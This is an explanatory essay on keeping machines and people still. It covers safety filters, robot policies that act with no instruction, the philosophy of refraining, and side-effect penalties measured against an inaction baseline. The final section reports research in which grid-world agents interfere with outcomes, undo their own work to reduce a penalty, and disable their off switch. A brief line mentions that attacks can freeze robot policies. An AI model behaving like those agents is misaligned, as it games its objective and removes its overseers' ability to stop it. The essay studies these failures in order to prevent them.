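Suppose the filter runs ten times a second and the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 80 m from an obstacle. The main controller commands a constant speed. After a tenth of a second the car would have 77 m left, more than the 75 m it needs to stop, so the filter allows the command. Repeating it would leave only 74 m, so the filter blocks it, and the car brakes and stops 2 m short of the obstacle. The filter has to check the predicted state because once the car has left the safe set, braking can no longer prevent the crash.

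This arrangement of a complex main controller, a simple fallback and a switch between them is called the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Engineers need to prove only that the fallback and the switch are safe, so the main controller can be anything, including a neural network that nobody fully understands.

Some filters change the command as little as possible instead of handing over control completely. In the example, with 77 m left, braking at about 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second would keep the car just inside the safe set. After that, it would have no margin left and would have to brake at the full 6 m/s². This approach interferes less with the main controller, but it makes any error in the filter's model matter more.

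Most machines are too complicated for a formula like v² / (2a). A filter can instead simulate the fallback, often called a backup controller. In each cycle, it predicts the result of the main controller's command, then simulates the backup from there until the machine stops. If the simulation finds no collision, the filter passes the command on. Otherwise, the backup starts at once, following the plan that the filter checked in the previous cycle. As long as the machine starts in a safe state and the model is accurate, a checked plan is always available.

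The model is often the weak point. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the car that starts braking 77 m from the obstacle will hit it at about 21 m/s. Always assuming a wet road would avoid this, but the car would then need 150 m of clear road at 30 m/s even on a dry day. A 0.2-second delay in the brakes' response adds another 6 m.

The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the machine's state. A perfect model of how to pull over would not have helped the Cruise taxi, because its software didn't detect the person underneath it.

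A drone's state includes its battery charge. PX4 can start the return flight when the estimated flying time left falls to the time needed to get home, plus a margin. A drone 900 m away at 10 m/s, with 30 seconds needed for landing, would have to turn back with at least two minutes of flight left. According to PX4's documentation, if there is no estimate of the flying time left, this failsafe never triggers and gives no warning. The drone then has only the ordinary low-battery failsafe, which responds at a fixed charge regardless of the distance home.

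## Learned robot policies told to hold still

A robot would need its fallback controller less often if its main policy could stay still when it had no task. Vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which follow written instructions, are bad at this, largely because of the recordings they learn from.

### What the training data contain

To make a recording, a person usually steers the robot through a task by remote control. At each step, a computer stores the camera images, the robot's action and the instruction for the task. Training then adjusts the neural network until its output for each set of images is close to the recorded action. Researchers call this behaviour cloning.

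*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a policy trained this way on about 970,000 demonstrations. Each of its actions has seven numbers. Three move the hand, three rotate it and one controls the gripper.

A demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the robot has completed the task. Nobody records a robot waiting ten minutes for an instruction. Some recordings include pauses, for example when the operator hesitates, but these are labeled with the task instruction, so they teach the policy to stay still after someone has told it to act.

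OpenVLA's developers ran into this problem with BridgeData V2, one of their sources of demonstrations. The first recorded action in every demonstration was all zeros, and so were many others. A policy trained on this data often predicted all-zero actions and froze during tests.

A short pause in the training data can become an endless one when the policy's only input is the current image, which doesn't show when the pause should end. If the policy outputs zeros, the arm stays where it is, the next image looks the same, and the policy outputs zeros again.

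Deleting the first step of each demonstration stopped most of the freezing. The developers couldn't do this for RT-2-X, an older, larger policy they used for comparison, because they had no way to retrain it. Its most likely action was often all zeros, so they always used its second most likely action. RT-2-X's own developers had done the same. Switching to the second choice only when the first was all zeros worked less well, possibly because the extra query briefly interrupted the robot's movement.

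For LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, OpenVLA's developers went further and deleted every no-op, which they defined as an action that barely moved or rotated the hand and left the gripper's state unchanged. They call this step crucial for policies like theirs, which otherwise freeze indefinitely in certain states. Others copied it. *VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites OpenVLA as its precedent.

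The filter makes sense if the only goal is to complete tasks. But it uses only the size of the action, so it can't distinguish a hesitation from a useful pause, such as waiting for a bottle to stop dripping. It also removes nearly all the examples of stillness in the data.

Keeping the no-ops would not have taught the policy when to wait, though. The policy would need training examples for that, in which the instruction is missing or makes no sense and the correct response is to hold still.

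### Six policies without a task

Jang and colleagues tested VLA policies to see what the instruction controls. They used one simulated LIBERO kitchen with a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle, cream cheese, a cabinet, a stove and a wine rack. The robot can do ten tasks there, such as putting the bowl on the plate or turning on the stove.

They tested six checkpoints (saved versions of trained networks), five of them public and one they trained themselves. Each checkpoint started from the same 200 object arrangements, with the same random seeds, and had 300 steps to act. Only the instruction changed, so it must have caused any difference between two runs of the same checkpoint.

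Some instructions named one of the ten tasks. Others were empty, vague ("do something") or meaningless ("xxx"). Still others looked like proper instructions but asked for something impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", or named an object that wasn't there.

The researchers counted a run as a non-start if the hand stayed within 5 cm of its starting position, the gripper's fingers touched no object or fixture, and the robot completed no task. An arm that the software held in place moved a few millimetres at most, whereas reaching for an object moved it tens of centimetres. The definition is generous, since a hand could move 4 cm and still count as not having started.

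When given an empty instruction, all six checkpoints started moving in every run. Five of them even completed one of the ten tasks, in 30.5 to 94.0% of runs.

| Checkpoint | Completed the requested task | Completed any task, empty instruction | Completed any task, "do something" |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, trained by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% |
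| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, official | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |

Despite its low numbers, SmolVLA moved instead of waiting. With an empty instruction, its gripper went to the stove first in 198 of 200 runs. With "do something", it touched nothing in 153 runs, but its hand still moved 5 cm or more in all of them, typically about 42 cm.

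With no instruction, most checkpoints tended to do particular tasks. π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 of 200 runs, while the official GR00T checkpoint most often put the bowl on top of the cabinet. The scenes were identical, so these tendencies must come from the checkpoints and their training. But when the researchers changed the random seed on the GR00T checkpoints, the same starting arrangement led to the same outcome only about half the time.

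The usual way of scoring such policies would hide most of this, because each of the 200 arrangements belongs to one task and the standard score counts only that task. Given an empty instruction, the researchers' own GR00T checkpoint completed some task in 63.0% of runs. The standard score counts only 6.5% of runs as successes, which makes the robot look as if it mostly does nothing.

For the two GR00T checkpoints, the instruction affected which task the robot did but not whether it started moving. They completed a different task in the same kitchen in 92.0% and 96.0% of runs when given the instruction for it. When the instruction was impossible, such as painting the cabinet, both still moved in every run, and they completed one of the ten tasks, such as putting away the wine, in 61.0% and 73.0% of runs.

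Software may replace an empty instruction before it reaches the policy. One package for running GR00T replaces it by default with "Perform the task."

### Attempts to make the policies wait

Blocking the robot's commands whenever there is no instruction would have prevented all 188 of the tasks that π0.5 completed with an empty instruction, but not the 180 it completed after "do something" or the 173 after "xxx". A robot that listens for spoken instructions will sometimes pick up a fragment of conversation, and this block would not stop the robot from acting on it.

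Jang and colleagues tried three other remedies. The table shows how often each one kept the robot still when the instruction was empty, vague or meaningless, and how it affected the robot's success on real tasks.

| Remedy | Non-starts without a real task | Success on real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Written prefix | 0% for all six checkpoints | Unchanged for π0.5, but down from 75.5 to 1.0% for SmolVLA |
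| Gate | 96 to 100% for five checkpoints, 66 to 100% for π0.5 | Down by at most 8 points for five checkpoints, and by 22.5 points for π0.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 87.5 to 100%, 1 to 57% and 25 to 81% in three training runs | 91.5 to 95.0%, compared with 92.5% without it |

#### A written prefix

The first remedy was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of every instruction. It never stopped a robot, and three checkpoints completed more unrequested tasks than without it. Training had taught the policies to connect sentences with tasks, but never with staying still. The researchers tried only one wording, but the result gives little reason to expect much from another.

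#### A gate

Before the robot moves, the gate gets two short series of actions from the policy, one for the given instruction and one for an empty instruction. If the two are nearly the same, the gate treats the instruction as having made no difference and holds the arm still for the whole run. Otherwise, it lets the policy act.

"Nearly the same" needs a threshold because these policies use random numbers, so their actions vary slightly each time. The researchers measured how much each policy's actions differed when only the random seed changed, and set the threshold above 95% of those differences. For their own GR00T checkpoint, it was 1.18. The typical distance from the empty instruction was 0.23 for "do something" and 2.67 for a real task, so the gate could easily separate the two.

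The gate worked much less well on π0.5, where it let through 34% of the "xxx" runs and wrongly held the arm in 22% of the runs with a real instruction. The wrongly held runs were concentrated in three tasks, including one that the policy tended to do by default. This would be expected if the gate detects only whether an instruction changes the first actions, because asking for a task the robot would have done anyway changes them very little. If so, an impossible instruction could also pass the gate if it changed those actions enough.

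The gate also can't stop a robot halfway through a task. By step 75, the researchers' GR00T checkpoint gave nearly the same actions for different real instructions, because its actions then depended more on the camera images than on the instruction. A gate that kept checking would therefore have held the arm in the middle of legitimate tasks.

When the gate holds the arm, it commands zero movement with the gripper open, which suits only an empty gripper.

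#### Training the policy to hold still

The third remedy added the missing examples of holding still. The researchers trained a GR00T checkpoint on 200 demonstrations. Each training example had a 15% chance of having its instruction replaced with empty, irrelevant or random text, and in those cases the correct action became zero movement, with the gripper left as it was.

Three policies trained this way with different random seeds completed no tasks across 1,800 runs with empty, vague or meaningless instructions, and they almost never touched anything. Their success on real tasks hardly changed. Of the remedies, this training was the most successful at preventing unwanted contact.

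But the policies had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task. When an instruction such as "open the refrigerator door" named an object that wasn't there, all three policies moved in every run and completed some other task in 66 to 70% of runs. They did no better than the same policy without the extra training.

Jang and colleagues conclude that the policy should determine, for every input, what it is about to do and whether to start now. They present this as a requirement they adopt, not as something they have tested. A check outside the policy is easier to test and replace, but it would have to determine whether a task is possible in the room as it is, which takes some of the same understanding of the scene that the policy needs.

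### Why a learned hold drifts

The policies trained to hold still rarely touched anything, but two of the three often failed the non-start test because their hands drifted. In runs without contact, the hand's largest displacement was typically 2.6 to 3.4 cm for the best policy and 4.8 to 8.1 cm for the worst, depending on the instruction.

A policy that chooses from a list can select the no-op exactly, but one that outputs real numbers has to hit a particular point, and training only brings it close. Suppose training penalises the square of the error and a normal step moves the hand by 1 cm. If the policy outputs 0.17 mm when the right answer is zero, the penalty is only 0.03% of the penalty for staying still when it should take a normal step. Training therefore does little to correct errors this small.

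Small errors add up if they point the same way:

0.17 mm × 300 steps = 51 mm

This is just enough to fail the 5 cm test. At 20 steps a second, the run lasts 15 seconds and the hand moves at about 3 mm a second, slow enough that a person might not notice at first. After a minute, it would be 20 cm from where it started.

Over many steps, a slight but consistent bias moves the hand farther than a fairly large tremble, because random errors partly cancel out. If each step's error is independent and as likely to go one way as the other, the typical distance after n steps grows with √n instead of n. Such errors would have to be about 2.9 mm per step to carry the hand 5 cm in 300 steps.

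These policies command changes of pose. Unlike a position hold, such commands don't return the robot to where it was when it started waiting. The gate avoided the drift because a programmer had set its commands to exactly zero.

Rounding doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Some policies, including OpenVLA, divide each number's range into bins and choose a bin. Suppose that a range from −4 cm to 4 cm has 256 equal bins, each 0.31 mm wide, and that the software converts each bin to the number at its midpoint. Zero then falls on the boundary between the two middle bins. Choosing either one moves the hand 0.16 mm per step, which adds up to 4.7 cm in 300 steps if the policy chooses the same bin every time.

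A designer could instead replace every command below 0.3 mm with an exact zero. At 20 steps a second, the robot could not move slower than 6 mm a second, which might be too fast for inserting a plug. A separate "wait" command avoids this, but something still has to decide when to use it.

### Stationary commands in video world models

Unlike a policy, which chooses actions, a world model predicts what will happen. Some world models generate video of what a camera would see if it moved as commanded. A user could give such a model a stationary command to predict a scene in which the robot does nothing, but the camera in the video may move anyway.

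*Action Forcing* (Sundar, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the viewpoint stayed still in generated videos when models were commanded not to move, using 32 real street scenes filmed from small rovers. The viewpoint moved in 75% of the videos from Astra, 44% of those from Yume and 22% of those from WorldCam. The test also wrongly detected movement in 6% of real stationary clips, but that error rate is too low to explain these results.

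Three other models, including the researchers' own, never moved when they should have stayed still. A seventh, minWM, wrongly moved in only 3% of videos, but it also failed 36% of the commands to move, nearly always because the picture hardly changed. A model that seldom moves will do well on any test of stillness, so a good score means little unless the model can also move on command.

Sundar and colleagues derived their commands from the rovers' recorded video, using a statistical method that sets zero at the average motion in the data. The rovers mostly drove forwards, so a command of zeros meant a little forward motion. To request stillness, the researchers had to send −0.0234 for forward motion and −0.0013 for turning.

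They also point out that a correct stationary command should fix the viewpoint without freezing everything else. Pedestrians and traffic should keep moving, so a video in which the whole street stands still would be a poor prediction of what happens when only the robot stops.

These were models of a moving camera, but *SelfWAM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a related problem with robot arms. It starts from FastWAM, the design behind one of the six policies in the kitchen tests. During training, FastWAM predicts future video from the current images and the instruction, without being given the robot's action, so its prediction stayed almost the same whether the action was to hold still or to carry out the demonstrated movement. Once the researchers made the prediction depend on the action, it changed gradually as they blended one action into the other. The paper illustrates this with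 example videos and doesn't report how often the stationary prediction was correct.

### What holds the simulated arm up

If a policy can't reliably hold a robot still, a safety filter can do so instead. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a filter to π0.5 that adjusts the hand's movement up to 20 times a second to avoid obstacles. In simulated tasks with moving obstacles, π0.5 alone caused a collision in 48.5 to 90.0% of runs, depending on the group of tasks. With the filter, it caused a collision in 14.0 to 34.0% of runs.

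When the filter can't find a safe movement, it commands zero movement and zero rotation of the hand. Park and colleagues call this an emergency stop, but it would not qualify as one on an industrial robot because the power stays on. The filter looks for a safe movement again at the next step, so the arm can start moving a twentieth of a second later. The command is closer to the software stop on the Meca500, which holds the arm still but isn't safety-rated.

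Staying still may not prevent the collision either, because the obstacles in the hardest tests move by themselves and could hit a stationary arm. The filter protects only the hand, and Park and colleagues report occasional collisions with the elbow and upper arm. Security researchers have shown that attackers can make VLA policies freeze, which could be dangerous if the robot is holding something hot or blocking someone's way out.

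The filter's stop and the gate's hold command both instruct a lower-level controller to keep the hand still, and that controller computes the joint torques. It must compensate for the arm's weight, or the arm could creep downwards, as the single link did.

The lower-level controller has to do even more on a real robot. OpenVLA produces about six actions a second on a powerful graphics card, while the Franka arm needs new motor commands a thousand times a second. The controller must therefore supply more than 160 sets of motor commands for each action, even when the action is to stay still.

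Simulation can show that a policy starts moving when it shouldn't, because that depends mainly on the network's output, but it can't show that a hold command will keep a real arm still. The simulated kitchen has no worn brakes, hot motors or lost data packets, and its runs last only 300 steps. A convincing test would use a real arm holding something heavy and last as long as the robot might have to wait.

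## A person standing still

Like a robot arm, a person has to hold up weight to stay still. When someone stands at a bus stop, their leg muscles work the whole time to keep them upright, even though they seem to be doing nothing. Philosophers disagree about when keeping still counts as an action, and about whether a person who keeps still brings about what happens next or only allows it.

### Why standing takes work

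When a person stands, their centre of mass is slightly in front of their ankles. *Distinct neural input strategies to motor units* explains that the calf muscles therefore have to pull continuously to stop the body from falling forward. One calf muscle, the soleus, pulls fairly steadily to support the body's weight, while another, the medial gastrocnemius, varies its pull more as the body sways.

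Nobody stands perfectly still. *Individual differences in intrinsic ankle stiffness and their relationship to body sway* describes an irregular sway of about 0.5 Hz, or one cycle every two seconds, mostly forwards and backwards. Most of the sway comes from noise in the senses and in muscle control, and breathing adds a little.

Ankle stiffness can't hold a person up by itself because it provides less torque than gravity does, according to Loram and Lakie's measurements, cited in *Unveiling Intermittency in the Control of Quiet Upright Standing*. The muscles have to make up the difference, but they respond late because nerve signals take time to travel and muscles take time to contract. One explanation for how people stay upright despite this delay is that the nervous system predicts a loss of balance and sends short bursts of activity to the muscles in advance.

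Ankle stiffness still helps, because it slows the fall and leaves more time for a correction. With slack ankles, a person whose centre of mass is 0.9 m up would topple about as fast as a humanoid robot, with the lean doubling every 0.21 seconds. If stiffness provided 80% of the torque needed to balance gravity, the lean would double about every 0.47 seconds. *Sway‐dependent changes in standing ankle stiffness caused by muscle thixotropy* (Sakanaka, Lakie and Reynolds, 2015) found that ankle stiffness fell by up to 43% when people swayed more. In this example, that would cut the doubling time to 0.28 seconds.

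A person lying limp on a bed needs none of these corrections, because the bed supports the whole body. They would stay where they are even if they lost consciousness, whereas a standing person would fall. Sitting also takes less work than standing. *Postural control in humans* reports that every muscle the researchers recorded was more active when people stood than when they sat.

### Frankfurt's coasting driver

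In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked what distinguishes an action from a mere bodily movement. A common answer, which goes back to Donald Davidson, is that a movement is an action if the right desires and beliefs caused it. Davidson himself described a difficult case for this view. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another climber on the rope, and this thought is so unnerving that the first climber's grip loosens. A desire caused the hand to open, but the climber did not let go intentionally. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), Di Nucci argues that the climber lacks control over the movement.

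Frankfurt answers that a movement is an action if, and only if, the person guides it while it happens. Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive if something would adjust it to compensate for interfering forces. For example, a person's pupils widen when the light fades. This is purposive, but it is not an action because the person doesn't guide it.

A person can guide something without making any adjustments. Frankfurt describes a driver who lets gravity carry a car downhill and, happy with its speed and direction, never touches the brake or the wheel. The driver is still guiding the car, because the driver is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and able to do so more or less effectively.

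The same reasoning applies to a person holding an arm out to the side. If someone places a book on the person's hand, the person pushes up harder to keep the arm level, so holding the arm up is an action even though the arm doesn't move. If the person relaxes and lets the arm fall, gravity moves it, as it moves the car. The fall is still an action if the person could stop the arm and would do so if a child walked underneath, but not if an anaesthetic had paralysed the arm.

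A person can also become unable to correct a movement partway through it. A straight arm 65 cm long takes about 0.4 seconds to swing down freely from the horizontal. If the person needs 0.2 seconds to react, they can't respond in time to anything that happens in the last 0.2 seconds of the fall.

The small corrections that keep a standing person upright are harder to classify. They serve a purpose, because they compensate for the body's sway, but nobody chooses each twitch of a calf muscle, just as nobody chooses when their pupils widen. A person can still guide their standing as a whole by deciding to sit down or shift their weight.

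### Refraining with and without effort

Holding still on purpose is one way of refraining from moving. In *Negative Agency*, Clarke gives the example of a mime who stands frozen in mid-gesture for many minutes. The mime has to monitor the pose and keep adjusting the tension in their muscles, so holding it is an action. Clarke argues that "not moving" describes this same action by what it is not.

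But refraining doesn't always involve an action. Suppose a woman is standing with her arms hanging at her sides when she sees a box of chocolates and decides not to take one. Gravity keeps her arms where they are, so she doesn't have to do anything to keep them away from the box.

Another philosopher, Michael Smith, thinks she is acting even here, because she makes sure her arm doesn't move towards the chocolates. He thinks any position of the body can count as a bodily movement. Clarke replies that the chocolates also stay where they are because she doesn't move them. Their position is under her control, but she isn't controlling it, and the same may be true of her arms.

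Clarke gives a set of conditions that are together enough for a person to refrain from doing something:

- The person has the ability and opportunity to do it.
- The person believes that they can do it.
- The person intends not to do it.
- This intention prevents them from doing it, but they could still change their mind.
- The person is aware that they are not doing it.

None of these conditions requires an action, although people sometimes act in order to refrain, for example by pushing their hands into their pockets to keep from taking a chocolate. Bruce Vermazen calls this displacement refraining.

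Clarke's reply to Smith also raises a problem for Frankfurt. If being ready to intervene is enough for guidance, the woman seems to be guiding the chocolates as they sit in the box. A defender of Frankfurt could answer that she isn't trying to keep them there and wouldn't put one back if somebody else took it, whereas the driver would steer the car back if it drifted. But that answer doesn't cover her arms. If someone nudged her hand towards the box, she might well pull it back. By Frankfurt's test, keeping her arms at her sides would then be an action, even though it takes no effort.

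### Bennett's count of possible movements

In *Negation and Abstention*, Jonathan Bennett examines how a person's conduct is related to its outcome by comparing two stories about a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In the first, a person pushes the vehicle and it rolls over the edge. In the second, the vehicle is already rolling, and the person could put a rock in its path but doesn't.

Bennett's book *The Act Itself* (1995) develops the same account. Conduct is positively relevant to an outcome if most of the ways the person could have moved would not have produced that outcome, and negatively relevant if most of them would have. Staying still counts as one of the ways of moving.

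Suppose the person has 1,000 equally specific ways of moving. In the first story, perhaps 30 of them would push the vehicle hard enough to start it rolling, so pushing it is positively relevant to the crash. In the second, perhaps 30 would put the rock in the vehicle's path and the other 970 would let it crash, so the person is negatively relevant. To show that rescuing movements are rare, Bennett pairs each one with a similar movement that just misses the rock, which leaves a huge number of movements that come nowhere near it.

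This matches the ordinary distinction between making something happen and allowing it. However, Bennett doesn't think the distinction matters morally in itself, because it seems irrelevant how many other movements would have had the same result. The distinction often goes along with how hard the harm was to avoid, which does matter. Bennett (1983), in *Positive and Negative Relevance*, notes that it is usually easier to avoid opening a gate than to close one.

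#### When staying still is the rare option

The best-known objection concerns cases in which only perfect stillness leads to the harm. In one version, Henry is sitting in a room where fine dust hangs in the air. If he stays completely still, the dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement will prevent this. Almost none of the ways Henry could move or stay still would lead to Bill's death, so by Bennett's test Henry is positively relevant to it if he stays still. Many people, however, think Henry would only be allowing Bill to die.

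Warren Quinn also describes the reverse case, in which any movement by Henry sets off a motion detector and kills Bill. If Henry waves an arm, he is only negatively relevant to the death by Bennett's test, because nearly everything else he could have done would also have caused it. Yet most people would say that Henry killed Bill. Quinn adds that it seems permissible for Henry to stay still in the dust case if that is necessary to save five other people, but not to move in the detector case for the same reason.

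Bennett replies that people's intuitions about stillness come from ordinary situations, in which staying still is just one of many ways to leave things as they are. Situations in which stillness is almost the only way to produce a result are unusual, so people wrongly assume that a motionless person is allowing something to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* supports this reply with an example from *The Act Itself*. A person sits on someone's chest, and any movement would relieve the pressure enough for the victim to breathe. If the person stays still, the victim suffocates, and few people would call that merely allowing a death.

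This example shows that a person can do harm by keeping still, but it doesn't show that Henry merely allows Bill's death when he waves an arm in front of the detector. Bennett's reply is therefore stronger in the dust case than in the detector case.

Bennett also imagines Henry sweating and straining to keep still until the dust settles. His stillness then feels much more like making something happen. Bennett explains this with Alan Donagan's test, which asks what would have happened if the person had exercised no agency. If Henry is sitting slack and comfortable, the dust would have settled anyway, so he allows it to settle. If he is resisting a terrible itch, he would otherwise have moved, so his stillness is an intervention. Bennett suggests that people are confident in calling something "allowing" only when this test and the count of possible movements agree.

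#### How to count movements

Bennett's test also needs a way to measure what counts as "most" movements. Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, points out that moving at more than half one's top speed would count as negative. If each possible velocity is a point in a ball, with its speed as the distance from the centre, the velocities above half the top speed fill seven-eighths of the ball.

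Bennett's test also has a problem with people who can make few movements. Woollard, in *Most Ways I could Move*, describes an almost paralysed man who can leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it further down. Either press calls a nurse, so calling her takes up two of his three options and seems to count as an omission under Bennett's test. Woollard thinks a better account of which movements are possible can solve this, and proposes a different mathematical way to compare sets of movements.

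### A door and a motion sensor

Frankfurt, Clarke and Bennett ask different questions, so they can agree about one case and disagree about another. One person is holding a heavy door open against a spring and can either keep holding it or let it close. Another person stands motionless to avoid setting off a motion sensor. The table applies the three accounts to these cases.

| Case | Frankfurt: is it an action? | Clarke: is it an action? | Bennett: relevance to the outcome |
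|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the door open | Yes | Yes | Positive to the door staying open |
| Letting the door close | Yes, if the person is ready and able to stop it | Not necessarily | Negative to the door closing |
| Standing motionless | Yes | Yes | Positive to the sensor staying silent |

The accounts agree that holding a door open counts as doing something, even though neither the person nor the door moves. The person adjusts their push to keep the door in place, and most other ways of moving would let it close.

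Frankfurt and Clarke differ when the person relaxes their arm and the door swings shut. For Frankfurt, this is like coasting downhill, as long as the person could still catch the door. Under Clarke's conditions, the person can refrain from holding the door without acting. Snatching the hand away is clearly an action, but it is still only negatively relevant to the door closing, because most other movements would also have let it close.

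The result changes if a wedge is holding the door open and the person kicks it away. Few possible movements would dislodge the wedge, so by Bennett's test the person is positively relevant to the door closing. Jeff McMahan uses a different test for people who remove a protection, based partly on who provided it and whether it needs continued effort. If the closing door injures someone, then by McMahan's test a person who stopped holding it merely allowed the injury, while a person who kicked away somebody else's wedge caused it.

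Standing still in front of the sensor is an action for both Frankfurt and Clarke, because the person keeps controlling their posture. It is also positively relevant to the alarm's silence by Bennett's test, because almost any other movement would set the alarm off. A standing person always sways a little, so the sensor has to ignore small movements for anyone to stay undetected. Waving an arm is an action by Frankfurt's test, but the person who waves is only negatively relevant to the alarm by Bennett's test.

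If the person instead lies limp on a sofa in front of the same sensor, Bennett's answer stays the same, since almost any movement would still set off the alarm. For Clarke, the person may be refraining from moving without performing any action, because the sofa holds their body in place. Frankfurt's answer depends on whether the person is ready to adjust their position if, for example, an arm starts to slide off.

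Donagan's test also separates lying down from standing, but only after someone decides what it means to stop exercising agency, which Bennett describes as being "asleep or on autopilot". A person lying on the sofa would stay still either way. A standing person would collapse and set off the alarm if they fell asleep, but would stay upright if their balance continued automatically. Whether standing still counts as an intervention therefore depends on whether the automatic corrections at the ankles are part of the person's agency.

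## Penalties that compare an agent with its own inaction

AI safety researchers ask a question like Donagan's about programs and express the answer as a number, using side-effect penalties. These penalties are meant to prevent damage such as broken vases or deleted files, even though nobody can list every possible side effect in advance.

### The penalty

Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

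r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world and s′ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and the designer chooses the weight β.

Suppose β is 10 and breaking something counts as a distance of 1, so the penalty is 10 points. The robot will walk around a vase if walking through it would only save time worth 2 points. It will still break eggs to make an omelette worth 50 points, because it ends up 40 points ahead.

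The penalty weight β is hard to set. Designers often start with a high β, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take the agent straight from doing nothing to acting unsafely.

There are also several ways to measure distance. Relative reachability averages the following quantity over all possible states x:

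max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

R is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the agent can reach state x more easily. The penalty applies when the agent makes states harder to reach, but not when it makes them easier to reach.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced, uses a set of goals instead of states. For each goal, V is the most reward the agent could still earn, and the measure averages

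|V(s′) − V(s)|

Here the penalty counts gains as much as losses, because an agent that greatly increases its own abilities could be dangerous. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent could disable its off switch. Agents with an inaction baseline disabled it when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted gains too.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, which requires no null action. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) uses this baseline to train agents to control chosen features of their surroundings, and penalizes any change in the other features since the start.

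But the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When the person eats the sushi, the world departs from its starting state, and the agent is penalized. With either of the distance measures above, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt, which the researchers call interference.

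The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. In another grid world, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an agent that has saved it keeps being penalized for the difference. Five of the eight versions of the penalty tested led the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which the researchers call offsetting.

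The stepwise inaction baseline compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead. The agent receives a penalty for saving the vase only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. None of the eight versions led to offsetting with this baseline.

However, a comparison of single steps misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When it finally hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in that step. Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what happens if the agent does nothing from then on. One rollout starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the first, so the penalty applies when the agent lets go.

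Even with rollouts, the agent has no reason to undo its earlier actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open a door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, inaction also leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The paper therefore recommends comparing the agent with one that has been inactive from the start.

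### What "being turned off" means for an arm

The two inaction baselines and the rollouts all need a null action. Krakovna and colleagues equate the no-op with "being turned off" for one time step, and in a grid world it leaves the agent on its square.

Turning off a robot arm could mean several things. Suppose the 1 m link from the earlier examples is horizontal, 80 cm above a hard floor, with a glass in its gripper. Assume the gripper stays shut and the glass weighs almost nothing.

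- If the motors lose power and there is no brake, the glass hits the floor after 0.36 seconds at almost 5 m/s.
- In damping mode, it reaches the floor after about 2.3 seconds at 0.3 m/s, and may survive.
- If a brake closes at once, the glass stays in the air.
- If only the policy stops running, the result depends on the controller beneath it, which may go on holding the arm's last position.

The words "for one time step" cause another difficulty. At a thousand steps a second, a slack arm would lower the glass by less than a hundredth of a millimetre in one step, and a brake that takes 0.05 seconds to close would need 50 steps. The no-op exists only in the calculation, because a real arm can't switch off for a single step in any useful sense.

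In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues avoided these questions by using a perfect model of what the no-op does in each grid world. In their 2020 paper, they acknowledge that switching an agent off is hard to express as a policy where no no-op exists, and they leave the choice of baseline to future work. The agents in that paper learned the effect of the no-op by trying it. In states where an agent hadn't tried it yet, the software assumed that the state would stay the same. For an arm in mid-air, this means assuming that the arm would hold its position perfectly.

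### A glass over a hard floor

The choice between zero torque and position hold can reverse which action the penalty favors. Suppose the arm must empty its gripper for its next job. It can throw the glass aside, which earns 5 points, or put it on a table, which takes longer and earns 4. The glass has a value of 1 if intact and 0 if broken, and β is 10. The comparison happens after the action is complete, by which time an arm with zero torque would have reached the floor.

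| Inaction means | Action | Glass in baseline | Glass after action | Reward if only losses count | Reward if any change counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero torque | Throw it | 0 | 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Zero torque | Put it on the table | 0 | 1 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| Position hold | Throw it | 1 | 0 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Position hold | Put it on the table | 1 | 1 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 |

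If inaction means zero torque, the glass breaks in the baseline, so throwing it incurs no penalty, and both measures favour doing so. The measure that counts any change, as attainable utility preservation does, also penalises the arm 10 points for keeping the glass safe, even if the arm ignores its job and only holds the glass.

If inaction means holding position, both faults disappear. The arm loses 10 points for throwing the glass and none for putting it down, so it puts the glass on the table.

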